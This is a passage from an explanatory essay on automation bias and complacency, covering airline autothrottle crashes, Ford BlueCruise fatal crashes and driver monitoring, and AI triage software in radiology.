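Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what the system is doing and what is likely to happen next. In the first two rows, more automation helped people while it worked but left them worse off when it broke down. This pattern is called the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall farther.

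The losses were greatest when automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. Among the six experiments that included this change, the correlation was +0.68 with normal performance and −0.90 with performance after a breakdown. At most four of the six measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 figure is much less certain than it looks. If the finding holds, a tool that only ranks hoists should cause fewer problems than a device that sets an aircraft's engine thrust, at least while people treat the ranking as information, not as an instruction.

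Five experiments found that situation awareness declined with more automation, four found no effect and two found that it improved. Because many of the original papers did not report effect sizes, the researchers used only the order of the conditions and whether the differences were statistically significant. Their correlations therefore show how consistently performance changed, but not by how much. Most participants were students.

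The analysis was also limited to how people performed when the automation had stopped completely and they had to take over. People could do worse when the automation fails silently and they don't know that anything is wrong.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict how people will perform in complex workplaces. They agree that the meta-analysis used reasonable criteria to select its studies, but they argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and would prefer to build design principles from what happens in complex systems. Research on driving is another reason for caution, since Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier findings on partly automated cars as mixed.

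### Does complacency explain anything?

Researchers can't judge whether an operator is complacent without first establishing how much monitoring the task requires. Moray and Inagaki argued in 2000 that an operator is complacent only if they look less often than an optimal observer would. Missing a failure doesn't prove complacency, because a person with several things to watch will sometimes be looking at the wrong one, even with the best possible strategy.

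In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson tried to calculate such an optimum for a multi-task flight simulation. In their model, the best monitoring strategy did not depend on how reliable the automation was. When they applied the model to earlier data, they found that people using automation whose reliability was constant and high had monitored inefficiently but had become more efficient over time. They concluded that this did not fit a complacency explanation. People who were becoming complacent should have moved away from the optimum.

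Their fixed optimum can be consistent with the formula above, in which people should look less often as failures become rarer, if a failure has to be caught within a fixed time. If a crew has two minutes to notice a fault before it becomes irreversible, looking every two minutes catches every fault and looking every 100 minutes misses 98% of them, however rare faults are. The best policy is then always either to look every two minutes or, if faults are too rare to justify the effort, to stop looking altogether.

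People may also disagree about whether monitoring is worth the effort. The technician spends time on every inspection, but the worker under the hoist suffers if the technician misses a crack. Monitoring that makes sense for the technician can therefore be too infrequent when everyone's interests are considered.

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, made a broader objection, using complacency as their main example of a folk model, an everyday explanation that researchers treat as science. They argued that such models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into parts that researchers can measure, that no evidence could prove them wrong, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant to cover. They proposed studying what people do and putting less emphasis on states of mind that researchers can only infer.

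Dekker (2015), in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, repeated a criticism that the psychologist John Flach had made around 1995. Investigators infer that a crew was complacent from its loss of situation awareness, and then explain the loss by the complacency. Dekker accused US investigators of this circular reasoning about a crew that took off from the wrong runway in Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006, when 49 people died. He also worried about the legal consequences. Prosecutors in one case treated an operator's lost situation awareness as criminal negligence, although in hindsight anyone can find something that an operator didn't know.

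In 2008, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to the 2004 criticism by defending the concepts of situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation, citing a large body of experiments on all three. They argued that these states are distinct from performance, that researchers can measure them through behaviour, physiology and self-reports, and that evidence can disprove claims about them. They did not name complacency, though it is closely related to the concepts they defended.

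The charge of circular reasoning is more convincing against accident reports than against the 1993 experiments. In those experiments, the researchers changed the pattern of reliability first and then counted the missed failures. The result could have gone the other way, as it did in the air traffic control simulation. But the counts show only that detection fell. They don't show what participants were thinking, and calling the fall "complacency" doesn't explain it. Dekker also cited Moray and Inagaki as having shown complacency to be "nonsense", but their argument about optimal monitoring doesn't go that far. The benchmark it sets makes complacency harder to prove, but also gives researchers a way to prove it.

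To tell sensible monitoring from under-monitoring, researchers would need to record where people look and how often, as well as which failures they miss. They could then keep the failure rate constant and give missed failures more serious consequences. People who monitor sensibly should respond by looking more often. If they didn't, even after learning the true failure rate and the new consequences, that would be good evidence of under-monitoring. Eye-tracking could also identify people who miss a problem despite looking at the right instrument in time, rather than because they look too rarely.

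Whether the technician was careless or was sensibly using the little time available would affect the choice of remedy more than the size of the danger. The crack in the bracket grows in either case. Reminders might help a careless technician, but a sensible one would need fewer competing tasks, quicker checks or an alarm.

### Turkish Airlines flight 1951

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 was approaching Amsterdam with its autopilot and autothrottle engaged. An autothrottle moves an aircraft's thrust levers automatically. According to the Dutch Safety Board's first statement, at 1,950 feet the left radio altimeter, which measures height by bouncing radio waves off the ground, began to show a height of −8 feet. The autothrottle then cut the thrust as if the aircraft were about to land (Dutch Safety Board, 2010).

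The autopilot was still following the radio beam that guides aircraft down to the runway, so it raised the nose to stay on the beam as the aircraft lost power. This kept the aircraft on the correct path for a time but slowed it further, towards the speed at which the wings could no longer support it. The autopilot was hiding the fault, as Bainbridge had warned automatic controllers can.

The crew added thrust only after the stick shaker, a device that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, went off just below 500 feet. Assuming a normal rate of descent, they had about two minutes before then to notice the problem. The aircraft crashed short of the runway, killing nine of the 135 people on board, including all three pilots, and injuring 120.

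Pieter van Vollenhoven, who chaired the Board, said the altimeter had failed in the same way twice in the aircraft's previous eight landings, as DW reported in *Authorities Cite Faulty Altimeter as Cause of Amsterdam Plane Crash*. HeraldNet's *Boeing altimeter blamed in Turkish 737 crash* (2010) described the fault as a common malfunction. Since the aircraft had landed after both earlier failures, people had some reason to think of the fault as a nuisance.

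The crew had signs that something was wrong: the altimeter's failure was visible in the cockpit, the engines were at idle and the nose was rising. The approach was already unstable at 1,000 feet, where the crew should have abandoned it and climbed away. But the aircraft had started its approach high and close to the runway and needed to lose height, so idle thrust would probably have looked normal at first.

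The crew also had other work to do. *Automation at Odds* (Lacagnina, 2010) explains that the captain was acting as an instructor while the first officer gained experience on the route under supervision. A third pilot was observing, and all three were qualified on the aircraft. Because they were all looking at the same misleading information, they were not the three independent safeguards an assessor might have counted.

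The final report attributed the crash to "a convergence of circumstances", according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Besides the altimeter, it blamed air traffic controllers for bringing the aircraft in high and close, and the crew for not following standard procedures. Its main criticism of the crew was that they had missed or dismissed signs that they needed to break off the approach. After the preliminary findings, a representative of the Turkish Pilots' Association had argued that the pilots could not have prevented the crash.

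Dekker, the critic of the concept of complacency, led the human-factors investigation for the Board. His *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* (2009) classed the crash as an automation surprise, in which an automatic system does something its users don't expect. He also examined the crew's training, the aircraft manuals and what he called "buggy mental models", or mistaken ideas about how the automation works. This suggests a remedy other than telling pilots to watch more carefully. Pilots who don't know that the autothrottle depends on the left altimeter may see the reading of −8 feet and still have no reason to check the thrust.

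### Sriwijaya Air flight 182

On 9 January 2021, a Sriwijaya Air Boeing 737-500 crashed into the Java Sea within five minutes of taking off from Jakarta, killing all 62 people on board. As the aircraft climbed, the autothrottle moved the left thrust lever back while the right one stayed in place. The left engine eventually fell to about 34%, while the right remained at about 92%. The unequal thrust turned and rolled the aircraft to the left.

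Maintenance records for the aircraft listed 65 unresolved autothrottle problems since 2013, about eight a year, according to AIN's *SJ-182 Crash Highlights Throttle Failure and Crew Error* (2022). Airlines could legally fly the aircraft without a working autothrottle because pilots can move the thrust levers by hand.

That reasoning is sound when the autothrottle is off and the pilots know they must set the thrust. It doesn't cover an autothrottle that is engaged and moving one lever incorrectly. The pilots must first notice the problem, but an autothrottle normally lets them pay little attention to the levers. The rule treated a missing autothrottle as a benign failure, but the aircraft crashed after the autothrottle did the wrong thing.

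Indonesia's accident investigators, KNKT, identified the engine readings, the position of the levers and the angle of the aircraft as signs the Sriwijaya Air pilots could have checked (TimesLIVE, *Faulty system, poor pilot monitoring contributed to Sriwijaya Air crash*, 2022). The investigators thought confirmation bias, the tendency to see what one expects, might also have affected the crew. The pilots had commanded a right turn and may have believed the aircraft was turning right when it was rolling left (AviationPros, *Faulty System Combined With Pilot Error Led To Boeing 737 Crash*).

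The aircraft also had a device that was supposed to detect unequal thrust and disengage the autothrottle, but the thrust still became dangerously unequal. KNKT also criticised the airline for inadequate training in upset recovery, which means regaining control of an aircraft that has rolled or pitched too far. The crew may therefore have needed help both to notice the problem and to recover from it. Indonesia now requires upset recovery training for all airline pilots.

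KNKT concluded that complacency and confirmation bias "may have led to reduced monitoring", as quoted in AviationPros' *Pilot Complacency Partly To Blame for 2021 Indonesia Jet Crash* (2022). The investigators were right to be cautious. They had no recording of the captain's voice, which made it difficult to analyse what happened in the cockpit, according to Reuters' *2021 Sriwijaya air crash*. They could establish that the levers were far apart and that the pilots did not correct them in time, but it is much harder to know whether the pilots had looked at the levers or what they were thinking. Dekker's criticism has some force here, because much of the evidence for complacency is the same failure that complacency is meant to explain.

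The maintenance history also makes this an imperfect example of people trusting automation because it seldom fails. This autothrottle failed often, and the altimeter on the Turkish aircraft had failed twice in eight landings. But until the crashes, the aircraft had landed safely each time. Repeated harmless failures may affect people much as a clean record does, because both make the next fault look unimportant.

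## Driver assistance sold as convenience

Airline pilots train for automation failures and usually have a colleague beside them, but most drivers who use partial driving automation have no such training or help. These systems, which engineers call Level 2, combine adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed and keeps a set distance from the car ahead, with lane centring, which steers the car. The driver must still watch the road, notice hazards and take over when the system can't handle a situation.

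Partial automation can reasonably be treated as comfort equipment because it works only when a driver switches it on, and the driver is supposed to correct it if it steers badly or misses an obstacle. The same assumption about correction can give a steering aid a low risk class under ISO 26262. Safety then depends on whether drivers using the system watch the road as closely as drivers who steer and control their speed themselves.

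### Crash rates with and without partial automation

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by car insurers, has found no convincing evidence that partial automation has a safety benefit. In *Convenience or safety system?*, Cicchino (2024) compared police-reported crashes in 17 US states with estimates of how far the cars had travelled. She studied Nissan Rogues from the 2017–2019 model years and BMW and Mini cars from 2013–2017, some with partial automation, some with only crash-avoidance systems, and some with neither. She counted only rear-end collisions and unintended lane departures, the crashes that partial automation could plausibly prevent.

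If the systems were preventing these crashes, the difference should appear on motorways and similar roads, where drivers mostly use them, and not on slow local roads. The table compares cars that had partial automation with cars that had only the matching crash-avoidance system, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Cars and crash type | Motorways and similar roads | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
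|---|---|---|
| Nissan, rear-end | 26% lower (0% to 45% lower) | 43% lower (20% to 59% lower) |
| Nissan, lane departure | 25% lower (0% to 44% lower) | 31% lower (7% to 49% lower) |
| BMW, lane departure | 11% lower (32% lower to 17% higher) | No significant difference |

The Nissans with partial automation crashed less than those without it, but the difference was at least as large on roads where the system would seldom have been on. Something else about the cars or their owners therefore probably explains much of the difference. Better headlights may be one factor, since the gap in lane departures on fast roads was wider after dark and, according to IIHS (2024), Rogues with partial automation were more likely to have the better lights.

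David Harkey, the institute's president, called partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats". The comparison fairly summarizes the evidence on benefits but is a poor guide to the risks, because partial automation, unlike heated seats, can lead drivers to stop watching the road.

The crash figures don't show that partial automation is harmless, either. Cicchino couldn't tell whether the system was on when a crash happened. In a Volvo trial that she cites, drivers used partial automation for an average of 8% to 20% of their miles on suitable roads, depending on the version. If the BMW owners used theirs for 20% of their miles, and it made lane-departure crashes 50% more likely while it was on, their overall rate of these crashes would rise by only 10%, well inside the interval in the table. A 50% reduction while the system was on would be just as hard to detect.

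Lapses in attention could also cancel out the benefits. Cicchino mentions a field study of Cadillac drivers in which hard braking was less common with General Motors' Super Cruise engaged than during manual driving in similar conditions. But even a perfect system would have a limited effect on total crashes, because the types that partial automation might prevent on interstate highways made up only 6% of police-reported crashes in the United States in 2021.

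### Emergency braking has better evidence

Automatic emergency braking is a safety function, and manufacturers usually include it in cars that have partial automation. It brakes only when a collision is close, so it gives drivers less reason to change how they drive. Cicchino found that Nissan Rogues with emergency braking and a collision warning had 49% fewer rear-end crashes on fast roads than Rogues with neither. Studies across many makes had found almost the same reduction. In insurance data, Rogues with these features had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property, and adding partial automation brought no further reduction.

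Twenty carmakers promised in 2016 to fit automatic emergency braking to nearly all their cars and light trucks for the US market. They have met the final target, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). A stricter federal rule is due to take effect in 2029, but the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), said in November 2026 that it wanted to postpone the rule until 2031.

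Drivers can easily confuse convenience and safety systems, which often use the same sensors. According to Carscoops' *US Escalates Ford BlueCruise Probe After Fatal Mach-E Crashes*, some Ford drivers reported near misses in which adaptive cruise control failed to slow the car and emergency braking intervened. Such a driver might credit the whole package with saving them and trust all of it more, even though cruise control, the convenience feature, had failed and emergency braking, the safety function, had made up for it.

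### What drivers do while the system steers

*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), cites several studies in which drivers used phones and in-car screens more with partial automation than when driving manually. The drivers also looked away from the road for longer at a time.

Some of this may reflect where people use the systems. Drivers choose when to switch them on, and do so less often on curving roads, where driving is harder. This makes it difficult to separate the effect of the automation from that of an easy road, and may be one reason Vasta and Biondi found mixed results in earlier research.

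Comparing versions of the same product avoids part of this problem. Reagan and colleagues (2025), whom the NTSB cites, compared earlier and later systems from one manufacturer. They found that the later systems could steer for longer without interruption, and that drivers using them did considerably more things unrelated to driving. Fuchs and colleagues (2024) found that when the driver and the car shared the steering, the car kept less precisely to the middle of the lane, but drivers stayed more engaged. The NTSB attributes this to drivers feeling the imperfect steering and so being less inclined to rely on it. Shared steering works as a remedy only in systems that require hands on the wheel.

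Instructions alone seem to have little effect. Mueller and colleagues (2025) found that drivers whose systems required them to hold the wheel triggered a hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average, or about every three minutes at motorway speed. In an earlier survey, Mueller and two colleagues found that owners of cars from three manufacturers considered it safer to do other things with partial automation on than while driving manually. Between 12% and 52% of owners, depending on the manufacturer, were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving. Drivers may look away because they believe the car has made it safe, and a reminder to be careful wouldn't correct that belief.

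Reliance can also hurt people when the system is off. Kyle Shanahan, an American football coach, had for years used Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which is a Level 2 system despite its name. In 2026 he bent down to pick up his phone, wrongly assuming that the system was engaged, and his car veered into oncoming traffic. He broke bones and suffered a concussion, according to Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer*. He had acted on a habit formed while using the software, which by his account was not at fault.

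### The San Antonio crash

On the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E travelling at about 75 mph on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane, killing the Honda's driver. The man driving the Ford was using BlueCruise, the company's partial automation system, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped roads. Neither he nor the car braked or steered away.

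The system had kept the car in its lane at a steady speed, as Ford intended. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow down for vehicles that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford chose this limit because the sensors can mistake signs and bridges for stopped cars, and sudden braking without cause is dangerous in fast traffic. Emergency braking was on but did not activate. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current camera and radar systems to detect a stationary car reliably enough to brake for it in such conditions.

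The driver was following directions to a charging station. In the last five seconds he looked at the central screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and back at the road after each, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The car covered about 170 metres in those five seconds, and he was looking at the road for one of them. He later told Ford he had definitely been paying attention.

He had a chance to avoid the crash. A woman driving ahead of him, in a car without cruise control, saw the Honda and changed lanes in time. The NTSB attributed the collision to his distraction and overreliance on the automation, and listed the system's failure to detect the Honda as a contributing factor. It also noted that the Honda's driver had a blood alcohol level about four times the Texas legal limit, which may be why the Honda had stopped there.

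### The Philadelphia crash

Eight days later, another Mach-E with BlueCruise engaged hit a stationary car in Philadelphia shortly after 3 a.m. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and a second driver had stopped behind it to help. The collision killed both men.

The Ford was doing 72 mph in a 45 mph roadworks zone. As in San Antonio, adaptive cruise control was designed not to slow for a stationary car at that speed, and emergency braking did not activate. The Ford had a feature that adjusts cruise speed to the posted limit, but BlueCruise did not require drivers to use it, and the NTSB inferred that it was off. Even with the feature on, the driver could have set the car to travel at 65 mph.

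The 23-year-old driver was impaired by alcohol, and possibly by cannabis, and was probably using her phone. The car's camera recorded her as looking at the windscreen throughout the last five seconds before impact. A picture taken two seconds before impact shows her holding a rectangular object near the top of the steering wheel. Prosecutors later charged her with homicide while driving under the influence, and the case still had no trial date in March 2026, Newsday reported.

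This crash is weaker evidence about automation than the one in San Antonio. A drunk driver doing 72 mph in a 45 mph zone might well have hit those cars in a vehicle with no automation. The NTSB listed impairment, distraction and speed as potentially interacting causes and didn't try to determine how much each contributed. Shortly beforehand, another driver swerved around the stopped vehicles but lost control and hit the barriers, so even a driver who saw them had trouble avoiding a crash.

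### What Ford could have foreseen

Ford had good reason to expect drivers to stop watching the road, though it could not have predicted either collision. The NTSB had already investigated several crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, an earlier partial automation system, and each time it named inattention from overreliance among the causes. In a crash in Williston, Florida, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. In another crash, in Mountain View, California, the driver had been playing a game on his phone.

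After the Mountain View investigation, the NTSB again asked six manufacturers to find a better way to judge whether drivers using their assistance systems were engaged. Ford was not among them because it did not yet sell such a system. When Ford launched BlueCruise, it included a camera that tracks the driver's eyes and a block on hands-free driving outside mapped roads, two safeguards the NTSB had asked other companies for. IIHS and *Consumer Reports* rated BlueCruise favourably against its competitors.

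Ford also knew that its cruise control would ignore stationary cars at motorway speeds, which left drivers to watch for them. Ford still let drivers use hands-free mode at up to 80 mph and switch off emergency braking while BlueCruise was running. Neither driver in these crashes had switched off emergency braking, so that option didn't cause them, but it let drivers remove a second layer of protection when they were likely to be paying less attention.

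Once the cars were on the road, Ford was poorly placed to learn from accidents. It heard about the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and about the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB. The cars sent Ford data about driving and alerts, but not whether the airbags had gone off. Tesla's cars report many crashes automatically, which partly explains why Tesla accounts for about 85% of the Level 2 incidents that companies reported to US regulators from July 2021 to December 2025 (2,439, compared with Ford's 35). These counts can't be used to judge which system is more dangerous, and the NTSB thinks the total is too low.

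### Eyes on the road

BlueCruise's camera tracks where the driver is looking. If the driver looks away from the road for five seconds, the car gives a warning. If the driver still doesn't look back, the alerts become more insistent and the car eventually slows down. But looking at the road for 0.2 seconds resets the timer, so a driver could in principle avoid every warning while watching the road about 4% of the time.

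In San Antonio, the monitoring system rated the driver as attentive for the final five seconds, with medium to high confidence. None of his glances at the screen in that time lasted long enough to trigger a warning. The car had warned him 29 seconds and eight seconds before the crash, both times because he had looked away for at least five seconds. Three seconds after the second warning, he was looking at the screen again. The alert may have brought his eyes back to the road, but he didn't look long enough to recognise the Honda.

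The NTSB estimated that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. The period was probably slightly longer than 30 seconds, because the total appears to include the whole glance that led to the first warning. The pattern of glances is still much more informative than any single glance.

The Philadelphia crash exposed a different weakness. Investigators put a volunteer in another Mach-E and asked him to look at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. The camera sits on the steering column and can't see anything between the wheel and the windscreen. Every time he looked at the phone, the system recorded him as looking at the road.

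Better cameras and stricter timers could fix both problems. Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for European buyers, expects the car to warn a driver who looks away for three seconds at a time, or whose shorter glances away add up to ten seconds within half a minute. The count resets only when the driver looks at the road for two seconds. Euro NCAP also expects the car to detect a phone held high on the wheel.

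The three-second limit would have given the San Antonio driver both warnings at least two seconds earlier. The ten-second limit might have helped him less. He had been looking away for at least five seconds when the second warning sounded, and he looked away for four of the last five seconds before the impact, a total of at least nine seconds. Unless he also looked away at other times, the extra warning could have come just before the impact.

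Even perfect eye tracking wouldn't measure attention. The NTSB distinguishes deliberate misuse, such as texting, from unintentional mind-wandering, in which a driver may face the road without taking it in. It also cites Victor and colleagues (2018) on drivers who see a hazard and do nothing because they expect the car to deal with it. Those drivers are attentive in the ordinary sense, so a camera wouldn't detect anything to warn them about. They are mistaken about what the car will do, much like the pilots whose mistaken beliefs about the autothrottle concerned Dekker.

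BlueCruise's camera isn't designed to detect drowsiness or alcohol impairment. Ford has a separate feature that checks for signs of drowsiness in how a person steers, but it works only during manual driving. When the automation steers, the car loses the information it needs to detect that the driver is getting tired.

Monitoring is still useful. A driver who isn't looking at the road can't see a stopped car, so getting them to look back helps even if they sometimes remain distracted. But a safety assessor who counts the driver as a safeguard would need evidence that warned drivers detect hazards and respond in time, because a record that they looked up is much weaker evidence.

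### The argument that a warned driver is responsible

Ford responded to the investigation by saying that BlueCruise is not fully autonomous and that it monitors drivers to make sure they pay attention, according to Newsday. In the owner's manual, Ford tells drivers to keep their eyes on the road at all times and adds that the system "does not relieve you of your responsibility" to drive with care.

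This has some force as a statement about blame. Both drivers had received warnings in the half-minute before they crashed, and the NTSB found that neither crash resulted from unfamiliarity with the system. People also know that driving drunk is wrong without reading a manual. If companies were held responsible for every reckless customer, they might withdraw features that most people use sensibly.

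Ford's manual says that the collision systems may have trouble with unlit vehicles at night and that cruise control is not a crash-avoidance system, but it doesn't say that above 65 mph, cruise control will not slow for stationary vehicles. A driver could read the whole manual and still expect the car to brake for a stopped vehicle, particularly after seeing it slow behind moving traffic hundreds of times.

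Advertising can also undermine the warnings. Carscoops reports that Tesla has described Full Self-Driving as "a guardian angel for you, and others on the road" and has promoted a testimonial from a man with cerebral palsy who said it let him travel wherever he wanted. The same article mentions a 72-year-old owner who struggles to see at night and believes her Tesla kept her from hitting a pedestrian. She may be right, but a person who uses the system because she can't see well is poorly placed to catch its mistakes. In a survey funded by the brake maker Brembo, two-thirds of more than 1,000 transport specialists thought advertising overstated what driver assistance can do, according to Claims Journal's *Misuse of Driver-Assistance Systems Biggest Risk to Road Safety, Survey Finds* (2026).

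Assigning responsibility to the driver also does little to protect other road users. All three people who died in the two Ford crashes were outside the Fords, whose drivers had only minor injuries. The victims had not agreed to supervise the system. Other road users' safety, like any controllability rating, depends on whether drivers respond in time, and a signed agreement to pay attention doesn't by itself make that more likely.

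### How regulators have responded

The European Union has required distraction-warning systems in new car models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. The systems must monitor the driver's gaze during both manual driving and partial automation.

The United States has no equivalent standard. In 2020 the NTSB asked NHTSA to develop one with SAE International, an engineering standards body, and then make it compulsory. SAE showed little interest. NHTSA continued its own research and presented some early results in November 2025. In March 2026 the NTSB replaced its request with a more specific one, asking NHTSA to require systems that add up short glances, recognise phones in the driver's line of sight and warn drivers soon enough to limit how long they look away.

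The NTSB also wants the US Department of Transportation to publish guidelines for partial automation. The department's existing policy covers only higher levels of automation, so it leaves out the systems that depend most on continuous human supervision. The proposed guidelines would set maximum speeds based on what the whole system can handle and encourage designs that keep drivers involved. The NTSB wants Ford's new cars to run BlueCruise only with emergency braking on and with tighter limits on speeding.

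NHTSA can act against individual models in the meantime. In January 2025 it opened an engineering analysis of collisions with stationary vehicles, *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025), which covers an estimated 129,222 Mach-Es. Such an investigation can lead to a recall.

Claims Journal reported in July 2026 that a Swedish transport authority had recommended voting against Europe-wide approval of Tesla's supervised self-driving software unless Tesla removes the software's ability to exceed speed limits. At the time, Chinese regulators were considering tighter oversight of driver assistance after a fatal crash involving a Xiaomi car.

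## When sorting aids and suggestions are treated as decisions

Partial driving automation steers the car itself. Many other non-safety features only rank cases or suggest an answer, and a person makes the decision. An assessor may expect a bad ranking or suggestion to do little damage, since the person will eventually reach every case and can reject any suggestion.

That expectation holds only if people judge each case about as well as they would have without the software. But people often see a suggestion before they have formed a view, and it can become an anchor, a starting point from which they adjust too little. Accepting it may take one click, while rejecting it means working out an alternative. When a tool meant to point out problems flags nothing, people can also assume there are none, even if the tool never checked for the problem in front of them. Much of the evidence comes from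 radiologists, who read medical scans.

### Triage software for brain scans

A large-vessel occlusion is a blockage in one of the brain's large arteries and a common cause of stroke. Treatment is urgent, but the scan that shows the blockage may be far down a radiologist's list. Triage software analyses each new scan and moves it up the list if it finds signs of a blockage. The software does not diagnose patients or take any scan off the list, so a radiologist should still read them all. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, has cleared more than 87 triage tools for various conditions over about a decade (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025, *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*).

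In April 2022, the FDA wrote to healthcare providers because information from hospitals suggested that some might not know what the stroke software was for. In the letter, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion*, it warned that an unflagged scan may still contain a blockage and that a tool may not be designed to check every artery in the brain. Providers who used the software for diagnosis could miss a stroke, and patients could be injured or die. The FDA did not say how many providers had misunderstood the software or whether any patient had been harmed.

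Vivek Bansal, a doctor interviewed for Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Issues Advisory on Use of AI and Machine Learning*, thought any over-reliance might come from teams trying to do the right thing for a patient under time pressure. Some tools alert the stroke team as well as reordering the list. A doctor who has received alerts for most of the recent strokes may find the absence of an alert reassuring before a radiologist has opened the scan.

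### How long unflagged patients wait

Reordering a list doesn't give radiologists more time. If every scan takes equally long to read on average, the time that flagged patients save is time that the others lose. Suppose the software flags a fraction *p* of all scans and saves each of them *s* minutes. Each unflagged scan then waits longer, on average, by

*ps*/(1 − *p*) minutes.

Mastrianni and colleagues, who work at the FDA, modelled a moderately busy clinic in which one radiologist is reading scans 80% of the time. If a scan takes 30 minutes to read, standard queueing formulas give an average wait of two hours without triage software. A stroke tool can analyse 30% of the scans in the model, and a tool of average accuracy would flag about 19% of those, or nearly 6% of all scans. If the radiologist finishes each scan before opening the next, flagged scans wait about 25 minutes and the others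 wait about 126 minutes.

A stroke patient whose blockage the software misses would wait, on average, only six minutes longer than if the clinic had never bought it. That delay seems small compared with the hour and a half the software saves other stroke patients.

Some patients face longer delays than others. Mastrianni and colleagues simulated a clinic with one tool for strokes caused by blocked arteries and another for subdural haemorrhage, a type of bleeding inside the skull. Neither tool looked for subarachnoid haemorrhage, another dangerous type, and patients who had it waited significantly longer than they would have without the software. Delays also depended on the tools' settings. With only the stroke tool in use, patients with subdural bleeds waited less than 15 minutes longer at the setting that saved stroke patients the most time, but about 50 minutes longer when the tool flagged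 scans much more freely.

These are close to worst cases, because the researchers assumed a single radiologist in order to estimate the largest likely savings and delays. They have not yet been able to check the results for several tools against hospital records.

AI triage can also make some waits longer even when the average wait falls. *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence* (Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues, 2020) simulated about a million chest X-rays using data from a university hospital in Hamburg. With AI triage, the average time to report a collapsed lung fell from 80 minutes to 36. The longest time rose from 890 minutes to 1,178, or nearly 20 hours, because the software missed some cases and sent them to the back of the list.

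At a more sensitive setting, the software missed 5% of collapsed lungs instead of 18%, but the longest time rose further, to 1,293 minutes. The extra false alarms may explain this, since every healthy patient who moves forward pushes somebody else back. A simple rule that moved X-rays to the front of the list once they had waited beyond a set limit cut the longest time to 979 minutes and added only three minutes to the average. These maximums are less reliable than the averages, because the longest time in a simulation can depend on a single unlucky case.

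Hospitals have published little about what happens to patients their software misses. *Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence for Abnormality Detection in High-volume Neuroimaging* (2023) covers two studies in which hospitals used AI to find bleeding on head scans and reorder the radiologists' reading list. In one, the median time to report a flagged routine scan fell from 512 minutes to 19. The software missed 26 of 86 bleeds in that study and 205 of 1,760 in the other. Neither research team examined how long the patients with missed bleeds waited or whether the delay hurt them.

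The benefits are better documented, though they vary. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) covers 11,252 chest scans from before and after a Chicago hospital introduced triage software for blood clots in the lungs. During working hours, reports on patients who had clots came 22 minutes sooner on average. At night and at weekends, when the queue was shorter, report times did not change significantly. The average included patients whose clots the software had missed, so for this disease the gains outweighed the delays. The comparison did not cover patients with other urgent conditions.

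### When no flag means no disease

A small average delay would matter little if radiologists read unflagged scans as carefully as before, but the software gives them a reason to read those scans less carefully. Mastrianni and colleagues assumed that 125 of every 1,000 scans in the stroke group show a blockage. At the average accuracy of FDA-cleared tools, the software would flag about 115 of these and 75 that show no blockage. Of the remaining 810 scans, about ten would show a blockage. A doctor who treated every unflagged scan as clear would be right 99% of the time but would miss those ten patients.

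Taib, Partridge and colleagues, in *Automation bias in action*, tested how radiologists respond to a missing AI flag. They tracked the eyes of ten people who read mammograms (breast X-rays) for Britain's National Health Service and had a median of 14 years' experience. Each read 60 examinations both with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it, according to Sánchez's (2026) review of the clinical evidence, *Augmentation or erosion?*

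These were omission errors, and the eye-tracking suggests how they happened. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers looked at these cases less often and for less time when the AI had marked nothing. False alarms did much less damage. According to Diagnostic Imaging (2026), readers remained good at recognising healthy breasts even when the AI wrongly marked something. Because Taib and colleagues included far more AI errors than a clinic would see, the experiment can't show how many cancers clinics miss in this way. But it compares the same readers with and without AI, so the loss is relative to having no software.

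*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises the possibility that sorting mammograms by risk unconsciously changes how much evidence a radiologist needs before calling something suspicious, because cancer is more common in one group than in another. Some loss of suspicion might be reasonable in the low-risk group, where a faint shadow is less likely to be cancer. But a safety assessor who counts on the radiologist to catch what the software missed needs the radiologist to be most alert in that group, where careful reading finds the fewest cancers.

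Software can also leave out a finding because it wasn't checking for it. A clear result from a stroke tool, for example, is no evidence that the patient isn't bleeding. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* shows that language models can leave similar gaps. Its experiments used 64 written radiology scenarios, each containing a lung nodule and a second, life-threatening finding. Four models mentioned the second finding in between 8% and 53% of cases when told to give a detailed work-up of the nodule, and in nearly all cases when told to report everything significant. A doctor who reads a thorough account of the nodule could easily assume that it covers the whole scan. In a test of 24 scenarios, a separate AI check with open-ended instructions recovered every omitted finding.

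### Wrong ratings and experienced readers

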